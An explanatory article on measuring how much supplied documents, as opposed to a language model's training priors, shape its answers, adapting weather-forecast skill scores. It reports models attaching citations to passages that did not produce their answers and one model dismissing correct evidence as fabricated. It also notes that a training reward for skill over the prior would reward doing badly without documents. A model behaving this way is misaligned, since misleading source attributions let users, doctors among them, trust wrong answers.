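# Measuring whether language models use supplied evidence or fall back on priors

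## Answers from documents and answers from memory

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model trained on text where "Berlin" follows "The capital of Germany is" thousands of times ends up with weights that favour "Berlin". It learns this fact as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone entering it directly. Researchers call what a model learns in this way its parametric knowledge.

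Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that facts and linguistic patterns are mixed together across billions of opaque parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or correct. Researchers can't simply look a fact up in the model, so they ask the model for it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this practice to an earlier paper, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested how many facts models such as BERT could recall without a reference text. Larger models recall more, according to the literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026), and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the training text.

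How often a fact appears in the training data is only a rough guide to whether a model will remember it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, during training, models lost about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a given stretch, while learning 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Wording also matters. *The Future of Facts* notes that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model that "B is A". To find a model's prior for a question, an evaluator therefore has to ask that exact question without supplying documents. The prior is the answer the model gives, or its probabilities over the possible answers.

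A language model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff and does not normally include a user's private files. The usual remedy is to place documents in the model's input with the question. This does not change the model's weights, but it changes the text the model is continuing, so a news report above the question can raise or lower the probability of each word in the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step by using a search system to pick passages from a collection and insert them before the model answers. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), for instance, the search system splits the collection into passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or word-pieces) and picks five for each question. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from those passages, end each sentence with a citation, and reply "I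 don't know" when the passages are insufficient.

A small natural experiment shows that retrieved documents can correct a model's answer. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the event. ChatGPT's reply began, "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) points out that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between.

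Giving a model passages to answer from does not switch off its prior. The same weights that hold its parametric knowledge also process the passages, and an instruction to use only the passages is just more text in the input. In her keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) cites studies in which models often ignored documents that contradicted what they had learned in training.

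### One question worked through

Suppose a model is asked "Who is the Pope?" in November 2025. The gold answer, the one the evaluator counts as correct, is Leo XIV, who was elected that May after Francis died. A model with older training data may have "Francis" as its prior, while a newer model may have "Leo XIV". The supplied document may be a current news report, an old web page that still names Francis, or something unrelated.

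| Prior | Document | Answer given | Correct? | Agrees with the document? | Would differ without the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | Leo XIV | Leo XIV | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leo XIV | Francis | Leo XIV | Yes | No | No |
| Leo XIV | Francis | Francis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leo XIV | Silent | Leo XIV | Yes | No support there | No |
| Francis | Leo XIV | Leo XIV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Francis | Leo XIV | Francis | No | No | No |
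| Francis | Francis | Francis | No | Yes | No |

Accuracy, the share of answers that match the gold answer, counts four of these outcomes as successes and cannot tell them apart. Only one of the four owes anything to the document: the model with the outdated prior that read a current report and changed its answer. In another the model was right because it disregarded what it had been given. The failures are just as mixed. A model that answers "Francis" from an old page has reproduced its document exactly, and if the user asked for an answer from that page, it did its job. (Which source ought to win is a dispute of its own, and a later section takes it up.)

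When the documents support one answer and the prior is another, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In a conflict, a single answer can show whether the model used the documents or its prior. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in the documents that real searches return, and that synthetic test sets exaggerate their effect. Most items in a test built from ordinary questions and documents will fall in the table's top row, where the prior and the document agree and a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

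A model can fall back on a wrong prior even when it is given correct evidence. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to show Google's Gemini 3 that it was November 2025, he supplied news articles, images and search screenshots, but Gemini's replies called them fabrications. Its replies accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool, as Storyboard18 reported.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain produced the reverse. He published a page on his own website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Their answers were false but faithful to his page, and they would hardly have given them without it.

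A model's prior is easiest to see when the documents don't address the question. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) describes a test in which models had to graph the causes and effects in two hurricanes, Irma and Harvey, from social media posts that contained no relevant information. With web search off, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.58 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely from its prior. Grok 4.3 declined to draw a graph for Harvey, which would look like a failure on a leaderboard but was the better response to those posts.

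Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with a passage that contained the key fact and once with a minimally altered passage that did not. The models were supposed to abstain in the second case, but most leaned towards answering. Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of the questions whose passage lacked the key fact with its step-by-step reasoning on, and 28% with it off. Some of these unsupported answers were correct, and Zhang and colleagues count those separately as leakage from parametric knowledge.

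### Correct, faithful, well cited, dependent

People who praise an answer as "grounded" may have any of four properties in mind:

- Correctness: the answer matches the gold answer.
- Context faithfulness: the answer agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not the documents are true.
- Citation of a relevant passage: the answer points to a passage that supports it.
- Dependence: the answer would have been different without the document.

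An evaluator who has the gold answer and the documents can check correctness, faithfulness and citation by reading. Checking dependence takes a second run of the model, because dependence concerns what the model would have answered under different conditions. The literature does not always separate these terms. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, so its definition of faithfulness includes dependence.

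Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a passage stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached the nearest matching passage, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

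Khan and Bhuyan reran that experiment on a smaller model with tighter controls. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They copied four words of its answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the input. Across their tests, citations moved in this way for about 14% of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third set and 3% on questions about web text. Both the model and the scoring differed from the earlier experiment, so these lower figures do not refute the 57%. The results show that the model's citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from. They do not prove that the answer came from memory, since the model may have used the Ledger passage and then mislabelled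 it.

In one example, *ProvenAI* (2026) deletes documents one at a time to see how each affects a model's response. Asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents that the test's annotators had marked as evidence. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is only a single example, but it shows that a passage can influence an answer without containing any evidence for it.

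Training can make a model's answers correct more often while making them depend less on the supplied document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested a small model on questions about scientific papers before and after on-policy distillation, in which a larger model supervises the text that the smaller one writes. They also tested it on altered versions of the papers, each with one decisive fact changed to support a different answer. Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the altered papers from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the model had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept that answer for the altered paper 20.1% of the time before training and 35.8% after. The training did the most damage on questions where the model had already favoured that answer without seeing any paper.

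### Contracts, patient records and the news

Most contracts resemble thousands of others, so a model asked for the notice period in a lease can often answer correctly from its prior by giving the customary figure. But the person asking needs the figure in this particular lease, especially when it differs from the customary one. In those cases, an answer from the prior is wrong but sounds normal. A model that answers from its prior would still score well on a test made up of typical leases.

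The gap is wider with a patient record, because the prior can only reflect patients in general, while one patient's allergy or unusual dose appears only in the file. Checking an answer against its source is also harder than it sounds. Wallat and colleagues single out law and medicine as fields where the documents are complex and misplaced trust is harmful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors tended to defer to an AI recommendation when they judged that its citation supported it, even when the recommendation was wrong and no source could truly have supported it. The evidence is thin, because the analysis of when doctors resisted advice covers 48 decisions and the study observed the quality of citations without varying it. Still, it suggests that a citation can lead people to trust an answer more than they should.

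A model's training data ends before today's news, so its prior is out of date. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess AI assistants' answers about the news, and the EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% of them. In one example from the study, reported in The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope several months after his death. One can't tell from that answer alone whether ChatGPT had no document, had an old one, or overrode a new one, and each fault needs a different fix. Few readers will catch the error by following the links, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

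### The measurement in brief

An evaluator can measure what the documents contributed by asking the model each question with and without them, keeping the model, wording and settings the same. Both sets of answers are scored against the same gold answers, and the two scores are compared. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) illustrates with two imaginary systems why the run without documents is necessary. Both score 0.60 with documents, but without them one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the documents added 0.50 for the first and only 0.10 for the second. The comparison describes behaviour over many questions and does not trace the computation behind any single answer. Weather forecasters have long judged their forecasts against a simple baseline in the same way, using a skill score that expresses the comparison as a single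 number.

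## Choosing the score: skill scores from weather forecasting

Meteorologists learned the value of a baseline from an argument about tornadoes. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, classing conditions in each as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. His published results showed that well over 90% of the forecasts had been right. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have beaten Finley by writing "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather at all. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the counts:

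| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (96.6%), but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). Nearly all of Finley's successes came from periods without tornadoes, which took no forecasting. Gilbert corrected for this by subtracting the successes expected by chance. Of 100 tornado warnings issued at random, about 1.8 would have been right. After this subtraction, Finley scored 0.22 on a scale where random forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Gilbert called the remainder "skill", possibly the first use of the word in this field.

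A language model's accuracy with documents can mislead in the same way as Finley's accuracy. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly with documents but would have answered 92% correctly without them, the 90% doesn't show that the documents helped.

### A cheap forecast to beat

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually one that takes no skill to make. The reference can be random guessing, persistence (forecasting that the latest observed weather will continue) or, most commonly, climatology (the long-run average for the place and season). As a reference forecast for Seattle's highest temperature on 4 July, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, suggest a smoothed version of the local historical record for that date, which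 anyone with the archive can produce.

Forecasters need such a reference because some weather is easier to predict. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is rarely useful, even though it is nearly always right. A desert forecaster will therefore have a better record than one on a stormy coast without being more skilled. Comparing each forecaster with the local climatology removes much of that advantage.

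A forecast gets a higher skill score when the reference it is compared with is less accurate. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) says meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. He adds that a weighted mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either one alone, and that using this mixture as the reference would lower the skill scores of many operational forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves would be no worse.

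### The formula and how to read it

The general form of the skill score, which Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, credits to a 1985 chapter by Murphy and Daan, is

SS = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

Here A_f is the average score of the forecast under test, A_r is the average score of the reference forecast, and A_p is the score of a perfect forecast. The numerator is the forecast's improvement over the reference, and the denominator is the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. The formula works whether high or low scores are better, because both differences change sign when low scores are better.

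A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than the reference. A score of 0.5 means the forecaster made half of the possible improvement over the reference. Scores below 0 mean the forecaster did worse than the reference, and there is generally no lower limit. Measured by accuracy against a constant forecast of "no tornado", Finley's forecasts score (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Gilbert gave the same forecasts +0.22, using random warnings as the reference and giving no credit for correct forecasts of "no tornado". A skill score therefore means little without the reference and the underlying score.

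Many forecasters use the Brier score, an average squared error that is 0 for a perfect forecast. Setting A_p to 0 simplifies the formula to

Brier skill score = 1 − BS / BS_ref

where BS is the Brier score of the forecast and BS_ref that of the reference. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applies it to language models that forecast events. On 4,974 questions the best model working alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, which looks excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But the reference, an existing forecast from outside the model, scored 0.0757, so the model's skill was −0.25. Combining the model's forecasts with the outside ones raised the skill to +0.03. The model had something to add, though nobody should have used it alone.

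### Two scores for probabilities

The skill formula can take any underlying score. For a model that gives probabilities, the two usual choices are the Brier score and the log score.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) over all questions. A model that puts 0.7 on the correct answer to a yes/no question gets (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it puts 0.7 on the wrong answer, it gets 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which suits multiple-choice questions but doubles the score on yes/no questions. The doubling cancels in a skill score if both runs use the same version.

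The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2 (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A probability of 0.7 on the correct answer gives a score of 0.36 nats, and a probability of 0.3 gives 1.20 nats. A perfect forecast scores 0, as with the Brier score, but the log score has no upper limit, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty.

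Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer is "yes" with probability q, and states p.

- Brier: the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q and nowhere else.
- Log: the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so it too is lowest only at p = q.

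Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that one of them is the linear score, which is the unsquared distance between probability and outcome. Under this score, a forecaster always does best by rounding a belief to 0 or 1, unless the belief is exactly 0.5.

This matters when measuring the effect of documents, because an evaluator might well report the average probability on the correct answer, which is the linear score reversed so that higher is better. Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes/no questions and puts 0.7 on its chosen answer each time. Irrelevant documents then make it certain of the same answers. Its average probability on the correct answer rises from 0.58 to 0.70, so the documents appear to have helped, though they only made the model more confident. The proper scores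 get worse instead, with the Brier score rising from 0.21 to 0.30 and the log score becoming infinite.

Plain accuracy has a different fault. Reporting an honest probability doesn't lower a forecaster's expected score, but neither does reporting any other probability on the same side of 50%, so accuracy treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same forecast. Accuracy would not change if a document raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.99, or if a misleading document lowered it from 0.45 to 0.02.

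### From the weather to documents

To apply the skill score to documents, an evaluator runs the model with and without them and uses the model's own prior as the reference forecast:

Skill over the prior = 1 − (score with documents) / (score without documents)

This version works for the Brier and log scores, where a perfect score is 0. For accuracy, where a perfect score is 1, the general formula gives the gain in accuracy divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without documents. A model's prior includes what it learned in training but nothing from the supplied document, just as climatology includes the archive of Seattle's July weather but nothing from this morning's weather map. In both cases, the score measures what the new information added together with how well the forecaster used it.

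Skill over the prior is borrowed from meteorology and is not a standard metric for language models. Researchers who calculate skill scores for models usually compare them with a different reference. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions about world events, an agent that abstains scores 0. One worked example asks who will win the 2026 Super Bowl. The forecast gives 0.55 to the Chiefs and only 0.15 to the eventual winner, the Seattle Seahawks. It scores below 0, so the agent would have done better to abstain. A score like this measures whether a forecast was worth making, regardless of where the agent's knowledge came from.

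Other researchers compare a model's scores with and without documents, but use different formulas. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) divides the gain by the score without documents. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores. *InfoMem* (2026) takes the log-probability of the true answer with the passage, subtracts the log-probability without it, and divides by the answer's length in tokens rather than by the possible gain.

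The most similar measure is Xia's, which divides the gain from the documents by a possible gain. Xia traces this kind of ratio to Hake (1998), who compared students' test results before and after a physics course. Hake divided each class's improvement by the most it could have improved, which is the skill formula with the first test as the reference.

The choice of arithmetic can change the conclusion. For Xia's two imaginary systems, with 1 as a perfect score, the measures come out as follows:

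| Measure | From 0.10 to 0.60 | From 0.50 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gain divided by score without documents | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Skill over the prior | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The first system does better on all four measures, but by very different margins. The measures can also rank gains differently. Raising accuracy from 1% to 2% doubles it but gives a skill score of only 0.01. Raising it from 98% to 99% is a relative increase of about 1% but gives a skill score of 0.50, because the documents removed half of the remaining errors. When accuracy without documents is close to zero, dividing by it exaggerates the gain. The skill score exaggerates the gain when that accuracy is close to 100%.

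### What must hold

The two runs are comparable only if they cover the same questions and use the same scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery note that weather forecast scores from different seasons or regions are not comparable, because one season or region may be easier to predict. The answer key must also be correct. If it still names Francis as Pope, giving the model a current news report will lower its score.

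The run without documents has to be a fair attempt. A model told to answer only from the documents may reply "I don't know" when there are none, and almost any document will then look valuable. Murphy warned about this kind of easy reference, which often inflates the skill score by accident. The run without documents must also leave room for improvement. If the model already answers every question perfectly, the formula divides by zero, and if it is nearly perfect, a tiny change in either run can change the skill score a lot.

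Skill scores can rank two weather services in the same city because both are compared with the same climatology, but each language model is compared with its own prior. If documents improve one model's Brier score from 0.325 to 0.216 and another's from 0.20 to 0.18, the first has a skill of 0.34 and the second only 0.10. Yet the second model gives better answers both with and without the documents. Skill over the prior measures how much a model gained from the documents, so it is the wrong score for choosing which model to use.

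A skill score is generally not proper, even when the score inside it is. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that it stays proper if the reference score is a constant fixed in advance. Here it isn't, because the prior's score depends on which answers turn out to be correct. Suppose there is a single question, the reference put 0.8 on "yes", and a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier skill score by stating 0.97 rather than 0.7. If the answer is "yes", the reference has a small error and the formula divides by it, so the forecaster's own error counts for much more. As questions accumulate, the reference's average score becomes more stable and the incentive to misstate the probability fades. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing this for the Brier skill score in 1973.

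An ordinary evaluation gives the model no chance to game the ratio, because the model answers without seeing it. But a developer who rewarded a model during training for high skill over its own prior would also reward it for doing badly without documents.

### Four questions worked through

Suppose a model answers four yes/no questions, first without documents and then with them. The table shows the probability it assigns to the correct answer both times, and the resulting penalties.

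| Question | Probability without | Probability with | Brier without | Brier with | Log without | Log with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.511 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.4900 | 0.0400 | 1.204 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.6400 | 0.8100 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| Mean | | | 0.325 | 0.216 | 0.857 | 0.671 |

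The mean Brier score falls from 0.325 to 0.216, so the skill over the prior is 1 − 0.216/0.325, or 0.34. The documents produced about a third of the improvement that perfect answers would have. The mean log score falls from 0.857 to 0.671 nats, a skill of 0.22. Accuracy rises from two correct answers out of four to three, a skill of 0.50. Accuracy changes only because the model changed its answer to question 3, so it doesn't reflect the improvement on question 2 or the harm on question 4.

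The Brier and log skills differ mainly because of question 4, where the document made a wrong answer worse. Halving the probability of the correct answer always adds 0.69 nats to the log penalty, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The Brier penalty rises by 0.32 in the first case but only 0.17 in the second, because the probability falls by 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. As a fraction of the total penalty without documents, the added penalty on question 4 lowers the Brier skill by 0.13 and the log skill by 0.20.

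The rest of the gap comes from the questions where the documents helped. The model's probability for the correct answer was still below 1 on these, and the log score penalizes small shortfalls more than the Brier score does, relative to its penalty at 50%. At a probability of 0.8 for the correct answer, the Brier penalty is 0.04, which is 16% of its 50% level. The log penalty is 0.22 nats, or 32% of its 50% level. The three improvements therefore add 0.47 to the Brier skill and 0.42 to the log skill.

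The log score suits uses where a confident wrong answer is much worse than a hesitant one. The Brier score is safer when the probabilities are rough. If an evaluator estimates them by asking the same question ten times and the correct answer never appears, its estimated probability is zero and the log score for the whole test becomes infinite. Evaluators should pick the score before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever makes the documents look better.

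The formula calculates skill from the two mean Brier scores. Averaging the four questions' separate skill scores instead gives 0.59, mostly because question 1, where there was almost no error to reduce, then counts as much as question 3. Even the correct figure of 0.34 doesn't show that one of the four documents made the score worse. JWGFVR warns about this kind of pooling and recommends breaking results into groups of similar cases, as long as each group is large enough to give a reliable figure.

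### Wheatcroft's three objections

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use skill scores as headline measures. Wheatcroft, a forecasting researcher at the London School of Economics, thinks forecasters should mostly stop using them for probability forecasts. His three objections also apply outside weather forecasting.

Wheatcroft argues first that the perfect score is often impossible to achieve. The atmosphere is chaotic and measurements of it are never exact, so even a flawless model could offer only probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening each time, the best possible forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Against a reference that always says 50%, that forecaster's skill is 0.16, which looks poor but is the highest anyone could expect. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide by the gain of the best possible probability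 forecast, but nobody knows its score in practice.

This objection is weaker for questions with settled answers. The notice period in a lease, for example, isn't a matter of chance, so a model given the right page can in principle assign a probability near 1 to the correct figure. The objection applies fully when the documents omit the answer or are ambiguous, because no reader could then be certain of the answer. In those cases, a low skill score may be due to the documents rather than the model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by replacing the perfect score with an attainable one, such as the model's own score when given only the gold evidence.

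Wheatcroft's second objection is that the ratio is biased in small samples. He proves it with a simple case. Two forecasters predict the same N quantities, and each one's errors are independent random draws from the same bell curve, so neither is better. Their true skill relative to each other is 0. The calculated skill score is 1 minus the ratio of their mean squared errors, and that ratio follows a known distribution, the F distribution, whose average is N/(N − 2). The expected skill score is therefore

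1 − N/(N − 2)

This is −0.25 with ten forecasts, −0.04 with 50 and −0.002 with 1,000. The bias arises because the ratio of errors can't fall below 0 but can rise far above 1 when the reference's errors happen to be small. Wheatcroft also simulated pairs of equally useful probability forecasts and found bias in the skill forms of both the Brier and log scores, but no apparent bias in the plain difference between scores.

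A small test could therefore make useless documents look harmful. The bias will usually be smaller than in Wheatcroft's example, because his forecasters make independent errors, while the same model tends to get the same questions wrong with and without documents. If the errors in the two runs have a correlation of 0.9, the same calculation gives a bias of about −0.05 for ten questions. If the documents change nothing, the two scores are identical and the skill is exactly 0. Using several hundred questions makes the bias small unless the prior is almost perfect, in which case the ratio needs more questions to become stable.

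The last objection is that the ratio hides how good the two forecasts are relative to each other. Wheatcroft accepts the ratio for simple distances. If the average error falls from 4 degrees to 3, a skill of 0.25 means the error is 25% smaller, which is easy to understand. He sees no such meaning for probability scores. A difference in log scores measures the information gained and can be converted back into probabilities. In the four-question example, a gain of 0.19 nats means that the documents multiplied the probability of the correct answer by a geometric average of about 1.21. The log skill of 0.22 can't be converted this way.

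A skill of 0.50 can correspond to very different changes in probability. If documents lower a model's mean log score from 4 nats to 2, the typical probability of the correct answer rises from about 0.02 to 0.14, a sevenfold increase. If they lower it from 0.2 nats to 0.1, the probability rises only from 0.82 to 0.90. Wheatcroft also notes that skill scores built on different measures aren't comparable, even though they share a scale, so the 0.34 and 0.22 above don't show that one effect is larger than the other.

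He concludes that raw scores are usually better, and sees no persuasive argument for the ratio. Jolliffe and Stephenson are milder, but they too suggest that forecasters could avoid the word "skill" and present the scores side by side. Still, the ratio is useful because the plain difference depends on how much a model can improve. A model whose Brier score without documents is 0.05 can't improve by more than 0.05. On a harder set of questions, where it starts from 0.30, it could gain 0.10, which is only a third of the possible improvement. The plain difference would make that gain look twice as good as a perfect result on the easier set. The ratio divides the gain by the largest gain possible, which is what an evaluator needs when comparing how fully a model used documents on easy and hard questions.

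It makes sense to publish both the difference and the skill score, along with the two scores they come from. For the four questions, the Brier entry would list 0.325 without documents, 0.216 with them, a difference of 0.109, and a skill score of 0.34. Readers who distrust the ratio can then ignore it, and the score without documents shows how much room there was for improvement.

Any test of whether the documents really changed the model's performance should use the plain difference in scores. Wheatcroft recommends the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the per-question differences, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between samples. Bootstrapping the ratio instead would bias the test towards the reference, so the result would too often be that the model did better without the documents.

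## Measuring what the model answers without documents

To measure a model's prior, an evaluator has to withhold the documents and switch off web search and other tools. *Memory in Large Language Models* recommends running the same questions under three conditions: from the model's parameters alone, with documents from a fixed collection, and with live search. Only the first condition measures the prior.

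A single reply to each question is enough to calculate accuracy, but the Brier and log scores also require the probability that the model assigns to the gold answer. Researchers get this probability by reading the model's token probabilities, asking the same question many times, or asking the model to state it as a number.

### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence

Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions. The model's next token is the letter of an option, so its probabilities for A, B, C and D are the prior. This takes one run per question, but it requires access to the probabilities, which many companies don't offer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use token probabilities for only one of its three main models, the open-weight Llama 3 8B, because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't support the method.

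The probability of a longer answer is harder to measure. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact wording. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. In this example it is 0.71. But the geometric means of several competing answers can add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities, and putting them into a proper scoring rule doesn't give a proper score. The product covers only one wording, while the model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

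Token scores also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to questions from four datasets and measured the geometric mean of each answer's token scores after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The wording of the instruction mattered much more than where the answer began. Evaluators should therefore use the same instruction with and without documents. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain may come from the instruction.

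Repeated sampling needs only the model's replies. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the answers. If 70 of 100 replies name Francis as Pope, the prior for Francis is 0.7. This requires a temperature of 1, the setting at which the model picks each token with the probability it computed. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token, so nearly all the replies will be the same.

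The evaluator then has to group replies that mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and grouped two answers together if a second model judged that each implied the other. This method can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues, who wanted to detect false answers, warn that sampling can't expose an error that a model repeats every time. This doesn't matter when measuring a prior, since a reference forecast should include the model's consistent mistakes.

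Small samples make the prior look worse than it is. Suppose the model would give "yes" with a true probability p, and the evaluator estimates it from n replies. The expected Brier score on a yes/no question is then

(p − outcome)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term comes only from sampling noise. With p = 0.5, it raises the score from 0.25 to 0.275 with ten replies, but only to 0.2525 with 100. If documents make the model certain of its answer, the noise disappears from that run but stays in the reference, which makes the documents look more helpful than they are. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) from each question's score, where p̂ is the observed share of "yes" replies.

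The shares also needn't match how often the model is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that shares and accuracy matched well in base models, which have learned only to continue text, when the answers were a word or a sentence long. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, broke the match, and so did step-by-step reasoning. An overconfident prior is still the model's prior, but it can make useless documents look helpful. Suppose a model gives the same reply to each yes/no question every time and is right on 60% of them, for a Brier score of 0.40. If irrelevant documents make it give each of those replies only 60% of the time, its Brier score improves to 0.24. The skill score is then 0.40 even though the model still favours the same answers, so accuracy should be reported alongside skill.

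The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model writes an answer and a number between 0 and 1 in one reply, which any chatbot can do. However, the number is only loosely related to the other measures. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the answers' token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence in the correct answer than in a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer the lower number.

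Scores based on stated confidence can also hide a document's contribution. Stated confidence is usually the model's probability that its own answer is right, and Zong and colleagues calculate their Brier scores from it. Suppose a model without documents guesses that Francis is Pope and states a confidence of 0.05. The guess is wrong, so the Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025. With a current news report, the model answers "Leo XIV" with a confidence of 0.95 and scores 0.0025 again. The document appears to have added nothing, although the model couldn't name the Pope without it. Measuring the document's contribution requires the probability of the gold answer in both runs, and "Francis, 0.05" doesn't show how much of the other 0.95 the model would give to "Leo XIV". *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer by prompting the model for probabilities that add up to 1 across several candidate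 answers, with "None of the above" as a candidate on open-ended questions.

| Method | Needs | Runs per question | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | 1 | Changes with the prompt and the wording of the answer |
| Repeated sampling | Replies, and a way to group them | Often 10 to 100 | Sampling noise, wrong grouping |
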